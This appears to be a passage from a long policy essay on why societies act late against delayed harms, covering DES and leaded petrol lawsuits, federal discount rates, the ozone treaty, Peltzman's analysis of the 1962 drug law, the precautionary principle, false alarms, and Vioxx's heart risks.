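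The survey defined prevention as spending "ahead to prevent a future disaster", which makes prevention sound certain to work. Its results are consistent with the Malawian experiment, which suggests that people value prevention when they know it is effective. Voters rarely know this, since nobody can see the flood that a wall prevented. The programme in Mexico City may have been an exception because households could notice their own water supply improving.

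Politicians may also misjudge voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief based on research from 2022, reports that voters wanted more money for both, but legislators were still more willing to fund relief than preparedness. If legislators expect no credit for prevention, they have little reason to publicise it, which makes it harder for voters to reward them for it.

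All this research concerns disasters that everyone can see when they happen. A politician who prevented brain damage from lead in 1950 would have had even less to show for it, and one who failed to prevent it faced no angry victims. American political appointees also stay for only about two years on average, as Olson and Rejeski note in their work on slow environmental threats. About ten in a row could therefore hold a post between a pregnant woman's first DES tablet and her daughter's cancer. Officials also tend to fear publicly visible errors more than hidden ones.

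### Why lawsuits come too late

In principle, courts can deter harms that no regulator has noticed. A firm that expects to pay for any injury it causes has a reason to look for dangers and remove them, though it also has a reason to keep quiet about what it finds. A long delay before the injury appears weakens this deterrent in several ways.

Before she could sue, a woman who developed cancer in 1970 because of DES had to find out who had made the tablets her mother took around 1950. By then, doctors and pharmacists had often thrown away their records, and some had died. About 200 companies had sold DES. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed such women to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES on the market, with each company paying in proportion to its sales. The ruling was an unusual exception to the rule that a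 victim must identify who injured her.

Time limits on lawsuits can end a claim before the victim knows she has one. They exist for a good reason, because evidence decays and firms cannot defend themselves well against old accusations. But New York used to count its three-year limit from exposure rather than from discovery of the illness. Even with extra time for people exposed as children, many DES daughters lost the right to sue before they fell ill. In 1986 the state changed the rule and reopened expired DES claims for one year.

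A victim must also show that the product caused her own illness. This was easier than usual for DES victims, because their rare cancer seldom had another cause. If a product causes 1 in 11 of its users' heart attacks, no individual patient can show that it probably caused his. Lead cases would have been harder still, because a parent would have had to prove both that a child had lost a few IQ points and that the lead had come from petrol rather than paint.

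Even a victim who proves all this may find that the firm has closed or has too little money. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm worth $1 million has a 10% chance of causing $20 million of harm, and could remove the danger for $500,000. The expected harm is $2 million, so society would gain from the precaution. But the firm can lose only the $1 million it has, so its expected loss is $100,000 and it saves money by doing nothing. A large firm could pay the full $20 million, but if the claim would arrive in 40 years and its managers discount at 7% a year, they will value it at about $1.3 million today.

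In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (1990), Ringleb and Wiggins argued that firms deliberately exploit the delay between causing harm and being held liable for it. Large damages give a firm a strong incentive to avoid paying, and a long delay gives it time to prepare, for example by transferring its most dangerous work to small companies with few assets. They linked changes in liability law in the early 1970s to the entry of small corporations into hazardous industries.

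That pattern fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Liability can attract new firms even if every firm can pay its debts. For instance, if liability makes large-scale production more expensive, existing firms may produce less, and new firms may enter to meet the remaining demand. Counting small corporations can't show which explanation is right. Better evidence would be that particular large firms had handed over dangerous tasks to firms that couldn't pay when the victims sued.

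*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared accidental releases of pollution in American states with different liability laws. Strict liability, under which a polluter must pay even if it was not careless, made releases less frequent and less serious. This effect appeared only after the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution had influenced which laws the states adopted. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. The findings suggest that liability can make firms more careful, at least when a spill is noticed soon enough for someone to sue.

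The asbestos company Johns-Manville, by contrast, was large and still existed when its victims fell ill. Calhoun and Hiller (1988) describe how powerful companies like it could postpone liability and sometimes escape it. But they also point out that such companies may be able to compensate people whose illnesses appear much later, and they dispute the view that Johns-Manville's bankruptcy reorganisation was a travesty of justice. Compensation comes too late to prevent the illness, but a large company that survives may be future victims' best hope of receiving it, even if the company spent years fighting earlier victims.

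### How officials count a harm 50 years away

American federal agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of major rules. Circular A-4, a White House document, sets out how to do this, including which discount rate to use. Under its 2003 version, agencies were to report results at both 3% and 7%. The lower rate was based on the return on long-term government debt, and the higher one on the average return on private investment.

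In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced both with a lower rate. OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) set it at 2.0% for effects up to 2079, falling gradually to 1.1% for 2164 to 2172. In January 2025, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) told OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and bring back the previous one. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the 2023 version had applied to proposed rules only since March 2024.

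The table shows how many deaths today would count as much as 1,000 deaths in the future, starting from 2026.

| | Deaths in 19 years | Deaths in 50 years | Deaths in 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 rates (2.0%, falling after 2079) | 686 | 372 | 154 |
| 3% | 570 | 228 | 52 |
| 7% | 277 | 34 | 1 |

Suppose a rule costs $200 million now and prevents $1 billion of harm in 50 years. That benefit is worth $372 million today at a 2% discount rate, $228 million at 3% and $34 million at 7%. The rule passes easily under the 2023 version, which uses 2%, but under the restored version it passes narrowly at 3% and fails badly at 7%.

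OMB's discount rate falls over time because nobody knows what future interest rates will be. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. A harm of 100 in a hundred years has a present value of either 37 or 5.2, which averages about 21. A constant rate of 1.6% gives the same result, although the average of the two rates is 2%. The low rate matters more over long periods because the high rate reduces distant harms to almost nothing. OMB applied this method to 100,000 simulated paths of interest rates.

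Whether 7% is ever appropriate is more disputed. Its defenders argue that investors could otherwise have earned that return on the money spent complying with a rule. According to the National Law Review, the 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate to reflect advances in economics. Part of the return on private investment is a reward for risk, so that return seems a poor guide to the value of preventing deaths 50 years from now. The 2003 version lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations, which somewhat reduces the effect of the reversal.

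These rates matter only for harms that someone has already estimated, because an agency counts a harm it doesn't know about as zero.

### Institutions that act early

Some institutions have protected people against distant dangers for generations. Dutch water boards, some of which date from the thirteenth century, collect their own taxes to maintain flood defences. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, governments of different parties spent over four decades building dams and storm barriers. Dutch law also sets numerical safety standards for the main defences.

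New Orleans had a similar start but a worse outcome. The federal government expanded the city's flood protection after Hurricane Betsy in 1965 and planned to finish by 1978. Healy and Malhotra write that the completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Katrina revived interest in flood protection for a while. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, but the wording is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

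Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, gave selected communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters. Participants valued it, and some people credited it with limiting the damage from an earthquake near Seattle in February 2001. The Bush administration cancelled it on the day of the earthquake. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share had been 1.9 points more favourable to them in participating counties than elsewhere, although other differences between the counties could explain this.

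The Dutch water boards have a permanent duty and their own income, so they do not need to win a new political argument every year. The FDA has a similar advantage when it reviews a new drug, because since 1962 a drug has stayed off the market while its review is delayed. Even before then, Frances Kelsey could hold thalidomide back without persuading Congress that it was dangerous. Project Impact and the 2023 discount rates had no such protection. One president introduced the rates, and the next ordered OMB to withdraw them.

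Olson and Rejeski propose permanent foresight offices inside agencies such as the EPA. These offices could keep agencies from forgetting a slow threat when their appointees change, but a forecast does not oblige anyone to pay for prevention. The Dutch also knew what they were preparing for, whereas an institution with a secure income and a clear duty can still miss a harm that nobody has told it to look for.

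### What best explains lead and DES

Mancur Olson's argument fits the history of leaded petrol well. Ethyl depended on a single product, while the damage was spread across almost the whole population. The company could therefore afford decades of research and advocacy that its critics could not. The argument also helps explain why the phase-out began only once car makers wanted lead-free petrol.

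Industry resistance explains much less about DES. The drug was unpatented and sold by many companies, so each had less reason to defend it than Ethyl had to defend lead. The companies also had little opposition to fight, because nobody was running a serious campaign for a ban. The FDA issued a warning soon after the Boston study, which is also hard to reconcile with a powerful industry blocking action.

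Doctors kept prescribing DES for 18 years after Dieckmann's trial found no benefit. The law explains this better than the cancer's latency, which explains only why doctors did not discover the cancer earlier. Before 1962, the FDA had no simple way to act on the trial, and after that its review of older drugs was slow. No institution had a clear duty to make doctors act on the trial, even though many people could have read it.

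Weak liability probably contributed to both delays. The makers of DES faced few lawsuits over the cancer until after 1971, and parents had almost no way to sue over the few IQ points their children lost to lead. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a firm only if the firm suspects a danger, so weak liability could have mattered more for lead, a known poison, than for DES. The research on elections is consistent with both histories but tests neither.

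Official discount rates do not explain the delays in acting on DES and leaded petrol. Presidents did not require agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of all major rules until 1981, ten years after the FDA's warning about DES. Cost-benefit analysis sped up action on lead. In 1985 the EPA calculated that the benefits of removing most of the remaining lead from petrol would far exceed the costs, and it cut the permitted amount by about 90% within a year.

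## Acting before proof, and the cost of caution, 1973 to 2013

Thomas Midgley, whose team had discovered the lead additive for petrol, also helped to invent chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases that could poison people or catch fire when they leaked, and General Motors wanted a safer one. In 1930 Midgley inhaled some CFC vapour in front of chemists and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. This time his demonstration was sound, since CFCs are harmless to breathe in small amounts, but the danger was in the stratosphere, where nobody looked for it until the 1970s.

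CFCs are the main counterexample to the history of lead and DES, because governments began to restrict them before anyone had measured the damage. In the same years, economists began to argue that American drug law was too cautious and did more harm than it prevented.

### Ozone, from prediction to treaty

CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. The British scientist James Lovelock found them in the air over the Atlantic and wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, studied where the gases would end up and published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974. Over decades, CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂) and then passes it to a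 free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine is unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The extra cancers from ozone loss would have been delayed, because both the gases and the disease take decades to do their damage. They would also have been invisible, because skin cancer is already common and no patient could have traced a case to spray cans. Molina and Rowland had worked out the harm from its mechanism, so they could raise the alarm without waiting for doctors to find victims, which would have taken too long.

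DuPont, the largest producer, promised in the mid-1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were a hazard. Ethyl had made almost the same promise about lead in 1925. This time customers and governments did not wait for proof. Sales of aerosol sprays fell, and the National Academy of Sciences backed the theory in 1976. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, before anyone had detected any loss of ozone.

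Banning CFCs in aerosols was easier than cutting their other uses. Their use in refrigeration, foams and solvents kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 level. Forecasts of the damage also kept changing. In 1979 the National Academy expected an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but by 1984 its estimate was only 2 to 4%. A government waiting for the science to settle would have become less concerned just before the worst news arrived.

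In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. No model had predicted such a loss, because the models left out reactions on icy clouds in the polar stratosphere.

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Researchers were still flying through the ozone hole that month to find out whether chlorine was the cause. Their results confirmed that it was, but came too late to affect the treaty. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. Governments therefore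 agreed to the first cuts before they had proof, on the basis of a prediction, but agreed to the full phase-out only once they knew the cause.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear warning about CFCs to 1974 and lists them among the hazards on which governments could perhaps have acted sooner. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs, came 13 years after that warning. The first US federal rule to cut lead in petrol came 51 years after a chemist warned the Public Health Service about lead dust in busy streets.

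A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because CFC-12, one of the most common CFCs, lasts about 100 years in the atmosphere, so roughly 60% of it remains 50 years after its release. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years despite the treaty's ban, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

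### Why the ozone treaty succeeded

What each company stood to lose seems more important than the common explanation, which is that governments had only a few CFC makers to persuade. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could hope to sell the replacements. Ethyl depended on lead and fought for half a century, although leaded petrol had even fewer producers than CFCs. American CFC makers also feared that Congress would restrict them alone, and by 1986 they preferred a treaty that would bind their European competitors too.

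The availability of substitutes explains the aerosol ban well, since manufacturers could switch to other propellants or pump sprays at little cost, but it explains the treaty less well. DuPont had looked for replacements for CFCs in other uses in the 1970s, but shelved the work around 1980 because the replacements would cost more and no law gave customers a reason to buy them. Companies brought most of them to market only after the treaty created demand.

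Fear of skin cancer certainly helped. In 1987, newspapers ridiculed the American interior secretary for reportedly suggesting hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty. The phrase "ozone hole" may also have helped. The hole is a region where ozone falls below a chosen threshold, so the phrase may have made the loss seem more sudden, as the lake records did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. But Britain and France, which had large CFC producers of their own, resisted deep cuts for years, even though Europeans get skin cancer too.

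The economic case for controls was unusually strong. In 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that their benefits would far exceed their costs. The EPA later estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. The benefit estimate is very uncertain, but it would have to be about 170 times too high for the costs to exceed the benefits. Even raising the discount rate from 2% to 7%, which shrinks a benefit 100 years away by a factor of about 120, would not have reversed the result. The EPA also found that the United States would gain enormously even if it acted alone, which removed the usual reason to wait for other countries.

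The companies' limited stakes and the lopsided economics, both unusual, probably best explain the treaty. The European Environment Agency notes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and borne by identifiable people, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and arrive later.

### Peltzman's case against the drug law

Caution can also do harm that nobody sees. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure this harm for the 1962 law that required companies to prove new drugs worked.

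Sam Peltzman, an economist in Los Angeles, first estimated the number of new drugs that companies would have launched without the law. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted a formula in which the number of new drugs depended on the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, the formula predicted about 41 drugs with new active ingredients a year. Companies launched about 16 a year.

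Peltzman then put a value on the missing drugs. If a patient would have paid $10 for a drug that costs $6, she gains $4, which economists call consumer surplus. From prices and market shares, he estimated that each year's new drugs gave patients a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million a year afterwards. At a discount rate of 10%, losing $42 million every year forever is equivalent to losing $420 million today.

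Peltzman weighed this loss against the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. He reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing a useless drug as they gained experience with it, so if many of the drugs launched before 1962 had been useless, their sales should have dropped. Their sales hardly fell. New drugs had 8.3% of their markets a year after launch and the same share three years later. He estimated the waste at less than $1 million in the first year, and the law's net cost at $330 million to $400 million for each year it was in force, equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

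The weakest step is the assumption that four years of experience reveal what a drug is worth. Doctors went on prescribing DES for 18 years after a good trial had found no benefit. Steady sales therefore don't show that a drug works, because doctors may be unable to tell when it doesn't.

Peltzman anticipated some of this and checked his result against expert opinion. The American Medical Association's reviewers had doubts about 16 of the 80 drugs they assessed from 1960 to 1962, because the drug might not work or a cheaper one seemed as good. For 1964 to 1970, they had doubts about 9 of 94. Even on a deliberately harsh reading, the waste before 1962 came to only $17.3 million a year, about a third of the surplus. This is much better evidence than the sales figures. But the share of doubtful drugs halved, which suggests that the law was partly working, though it could also be chance. Peltzman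 also left out combinations of existing drugs, which made up most of the products launched before 1962 and were heavily criticised by the same reviewers.

Another objection is that Peltzman blamed the law for the whole decline in new drugs. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more careful, and chemists may have used up the easiest discoveries. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They concluded that regulation had roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase. If the law caused 40% of the decline, Peltzman's estimate of the net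 cost would fall to $130–160 million a year. The comparison may understate the law's effect, because British rules had also tightened somewhat and British companies developed drugs with the American market in mind.

Both estimates leave out any injuries the law prevented. They also value a drug by what buyers would pay for it, which is a poor guide to how many lives it saves. The law probably slowed innovation, but these estimates cannot show whether patients were worse off overall.

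### Deaths from delay

Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that Peltzman, in separate work on safety, compared the harm from an occasional drug disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances, and suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting more risk. Seidman calls the analysis highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters or advances to expect.

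At a Senate hearing in 1973, Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman replied that he was not a pharmacologist and that his argument also covered drugs nobody had developed, but he mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs sold in Britain. Seidman explains that some patients with asthma or heart failure tolerated them better than the similar drug available in America. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. If American regulators had approved it, it would have helped some patients and badly injured others.

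Nelson's demand was still unfair. A death caused by a drug's delay is recorded as a death from the disease, and no one can name a drug that was never developed. FDA Commissioner Alexander Schmidt said that his agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Seidman attributes this to Congress's bias towards visible victims. Laboratory experiments give little support to the idea that people generally feel more for identified victims. Officials have reason to be cautious even without that feeling, because patients injured by a bad approval can be identified and the decision traced to a particular official, which is usually impossible when an approval is slow.

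The FDA's conduct supports part of this argument. It approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one sceptical official could block them. In 1973 it told Nelson that Americans had access to every important drug. A year later the head of its drugs bureau retracted this, while still opposing repeal of the 1962 law.

More recent critics, Charles Hooper and David Henderson, go further. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes them arguing that the law has caused deaths for six decades and was a bigger tragedy than thalidomide itself. They may be right, but Peltzman's figures are in dollars and can't support a count of deaths. *Peltzman Revisited* gives a clearer example, crediting the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits. However, each month of delay does far more harm in a pandemic than it does for an ordinary drug, and everyone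 can see the deaths.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules saying that lack of full proof is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. Governments adopted the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says they should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This rules out the argument that officials used in 1925 to keep leaded petrol on sale, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to act on or what action to take.

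Strong forms of the precautionary principle require more. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 holds that activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential harms. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity, as American drug law does.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option. Approving a drug might kill patients, but so might refusing it or delaying the decision, and the principle therefore forbids all three. In his view, people think the principle gives guidance only because they tend to notice some risks, such as a new drug's side effects, and overlook others, such as the disease it would have treated.

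The objection succeeds against a rule that bans anything that might cause serious harm, but defenders reply that a sensible version is narrower. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they have no reliable probabilities, would give up little by playing safe, and face an unacceptable outcome otherwise. CFCs in deodorants met these conditions well, but a new drug for a fatal disease does not, because patients give up a great deal by refusing it. The philosopher Daniel Steel added in 2015 that if a version of the principle is strict enough to demand a measure, it must not also forbid that measure because of its own risks.

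These replies save the principle by limiting its scope. For most drug decisions, regulators must still compare harms on both sides, as Sunstein wanted. They may also find a better option than banning a substance or doing nothing. In the late 1970s, American officials learned that nitrites in cured meat could form carcinogens, but nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes how officials ordered producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C, or a similar compound, that blocks the carcinogens. The nitrite left in the meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level.

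### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why the timing of such decisions is hard. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. His example was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from unsurfaced roads.

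Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct, avoiding dependence on any single one, and watching for mistakes. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. The same dilemma now arises in the dispute over how much evidence governments need before regulating AI.

Leaded petrol partly fits his account. In 1925 it had been on sale for about two years, and a ban would have been far easier than in 1970. But officials in 1925 had warnings from leading experts, so ignorance was only part of their problem. CFCs fit less well, because by 1974 they were in millions of refrigerators and spray cans, yet countries still replaced them at a tolerable cost. A technology does not always get harder to control with time, because chemists may find substitutes and another industry may come to want the change, as car makers did with lead-free petrol.

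### Counting false alarms

DES, thalidomide and leaded petrol are famous because they did so much damage. Anyone who studies only such cases will find that every warning was right and every delay was a mistake. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume has this problem. It covers 14 hazards, including asbestos and radiation, and in each, early warnings came before adequate action. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of precaution that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

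In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a second volume, partly to fill this gap. According to PreventionWeb, five of its stories show the benefits of responding quickly to a warning. The volume also includes a study of false alarms by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. Four met their definition of a false alarm, which required that regulators had taken mandatory action and that later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

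| Verdict of Hansen and Tickner | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

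The count is good evidence against the critics' lists. Critics had called ozone depletion a false alarm as late as 1994, and said the same of the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. But Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms.

Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either a real risk or a false alarm, 1 in 8 was a false alarm. If regulators had also acted in all 32 unsettled cases and every one turned out to be harmless, false alarms would make up 36 of the 64 cases, or more than half. Harmless products can remain unsettled for a long time. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer.

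Their definition also excludes some real costs of false alarms. The MMR vaccine scare does not count because no regulator restricted the vaccine, even though fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. A very expensive rule to reduce a small but real risk does not count either. The largest omission is the kind of loss that Peltzman tried to measure, from drugs that no company developed because testing was too expensive. These drugs never appear on lists of false alarms because critics have no banned product to complain about. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

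Acting on a warning can also be reasonable even if the alarm proves false. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped after about 40 million vaccinations because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease. It affected about 1 in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than 1 in a million others. Doctors noticed the extra cases within months because the syndrome was so rare.

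Vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have caused up to about 2,000 cases. Six of the first 107 patients died, so at that rate the full programme might have killed about 110 people. The 1968 pandemic had killed 33,000 Americans. If vaccination could prevent half that many deaths, then, counting only deaths, the programme was worthwhile as long as the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 0.7%. The officials' mistake was to dismiss one adviser's suggestion that they make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. Distribution would have taken time, but they could have kept much of the protection without injuring anyone in the meantime.

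A fairer test of early warnings would start with warnings whose outcomes were not yet known and follow all of them. The check on suspected drug reactions from 1963 did this, and later evidence confirmed most of the reactions. This suggests that doctors' warnings in leading journals deserve to be taken seriously, but the editors of those journals had already rejected weaker reports. Warnings from a company's customers, a worried parent or a campaign group may be right much less often.

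## Vioxx and the search for harms after approval, 1999 to 2026

The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's arthritis painkiller, in May 1999. The drug had met the requirements that Congress introduced after Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials, nearly three times the median that Bouwman and colleagues found for ordinary medicines in Europe. The trials had shown no clear rise in heart attacks. By the time Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, it had probably caused tens of thousands of heart attacks in the United States. Older people with arthritis often have heart attacks anyway, so their doctors had little reason to suspect Vioxx.

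### The heart attacks in VIGOR

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes. COX-2 helps produce pain and inflammation, and COX-1 helps protect the stomach, so people who take these drugs for years often get ulcers. Vioxx blocked COX-2 and had almost no effect on COX-1. Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to show that this spared the stomach. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or 50 mg of Vioxx a day, a high dose.

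Vioxx harmed the stomach less than naproxen did. In *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen*, Bombardier and colleagues (2000) reported that 16 patients on Vioxx had severe complications such as bleeding ulcers, compared with 37 on naproxen. They also reported heart attacks in 17 patients on Vioxx (0.4%) and 4 on naproxen (0.1%).

Patients taking Vioxx had 20 heart attacks in all. Five years later, the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), wrote in *Expression of Concern* that the paper had left out three of these heart attacks, and that at least two of its authors had known about them months before publication. The authors replied that the three had happened after the trial's cutoff date for counting heart problems. But the cutoff for stomach problems, where Vioxx did better, was about a month later.

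Bombardier and colleagues suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does by making blood less likely to clot, and that Vioxx had not caused the difference. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its data could not rule this out. But it was unlikely to be the whole explanation, because naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to turn 20 into 4, and aspirin prevents roughly a quarter to a third. With so few cases, chance could have exaggerated the gap. Even at the bottom of the 95% range, though, where Vioxx patients had about 1.7 times as many heart attacks, naproxen would have had to prevent about 40%.

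There was also a plausible way for Vioxx to cause clots. COX-2 helps the body make a substance that inhibits clotting, while COX-1 helps make one that promotes it. A drug like Vioxx, which blocks only COX-2, could therefore make clots more likely.

To make up for the missing placebo group, Mukherjee and colleagues (2001) compared patients on Vioxx with people given a placebo in four older aspirin trials. About 0.52% of the placebo group had a heart attack each year, against 0.74% of the patients on Vioxx. The comparison was weak because people with rheumatoid arthritis have more heart attacks than others whatever they take. In Merck's pooled analysis of its own trials, also from 2001, patients on Vioxx had no more heart attacks, strokes and similar events than patients on a placebo.

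After the withdrawal, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, combined the randomised trials in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, the trials included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk with Vioxx was 2.3 times as high as without it (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). The increase did not clearly depend on whether the comparison group took naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo, which counts against the theory that naproxen had protected the heart. They counted only heart attacks, while Merck's analysis had used a broader set of events and a different set of trials. Later evidence mostly supports their findings. *Use of Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs That Elevate Cardiovascular Risk* classed Vioxx as high-risk, and five of the six reviews it examined found that naproxen neither raised nor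 lowered the risk.

The FDA added the results of the VIGOR trial to Vioxx's label in April 2002, about two years after the trial ended. At the time, the agency had to negotiate the wording of such warnings with the manufacturer. Nobody completed a trial designed to test whether Vioxx caused heart attacks.

### A trial about polyps

The answer came from APPROVe, a trial in which Merck was testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that among 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, against 26 on a placebo. Because the comparison was with a placebo, no one could explain the difference this time by saying that the other drug protected the heart. Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, wrote that researchers had discovered the danger "only by happenstance",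 in a trial that excluded people with heart disease.

The difference between the groups in APPROVe became statistically significant only after 18 months. It may have taken that long to collect enough cases, although the delay made the harm itself look slow to develop. In a study of Californian patients, those who had a heart attack or died suddenly while taking Vioxx had been on it for an average of less than four months. If that is typical, the high background rate of heart attacks contributed much more than latency to the delay in finding the harm.

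### How many people Vioxx harmed

Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) carried out that study, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, using the records of Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation with more than 6 million members in California. David Graham worked in the FDA's drug safety office, where an early version of the paper caused a dispute. The team started with 1.4 million people who had taken painkillers of this general type between 1999 and 2001. They found 8,143 who had a heart attack or died suddenly from heart disease, and matched each with up to four members of the same age, sex and region who had not.

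People taking Vioxx had 1.59 times the odds of such an event compared with people taking celecoxib, a similar drug (95% range 1.10 to 2.32). For high doses the figure was 3.58, but it was based on only ten cases, and the range was 1.27 to 10.11. The records lacked information on smoking and aspirin use, so the researchers telephoned 817 of the matched members and found no sign that Vioxx users differed in either.

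Graham and his colleagues estimated the national total using risk ratios from Merck's trials, which showed twice the risk at the standard dose and five times the risk at the high dose. Pharmacies had filled 106.7 million prescriptions, 17.6% of them for high doses. The researchers assumed that between 7.9 and 12.4 of every 1,000 users would have had a heart attack each year without the drug. From these figures, they estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease.

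That range reflects only the uncertainty about the background rate. The choice of ratios affects the estimate more. The published totals correspond to about 7.3 million person-years of use, so the calculation can be redone with the ratios from Kaiser's patients.

| Source of the ratios | Standard dose | High dose | Extra cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merck's trials | 2 | 5 | 88,000 to 140,000 |
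| Kaiser, compared with celecoxib users | 1.47 | 3.58 | 49,000 to 76,000 |
| Kaiser, compared with people who had stopped taking painkillers | 1.23 | 3.00 | 31,000 to 49,000 |

Merck's trials assigned patients at random, so their ratios are less likely to reflect other differences between users and non-users. But the ratio of five came from VIGOR and depended on four heart attacks in the naproxen group. The lowest line could also be too high, since the Kaiser data for the standard dose are compatible with no effect. Tens of thousands of people seems a fair summary. Many of these people died. Of the Kaiser cases, 27% were fatal, and Graham's team cited a national figure of 44%.

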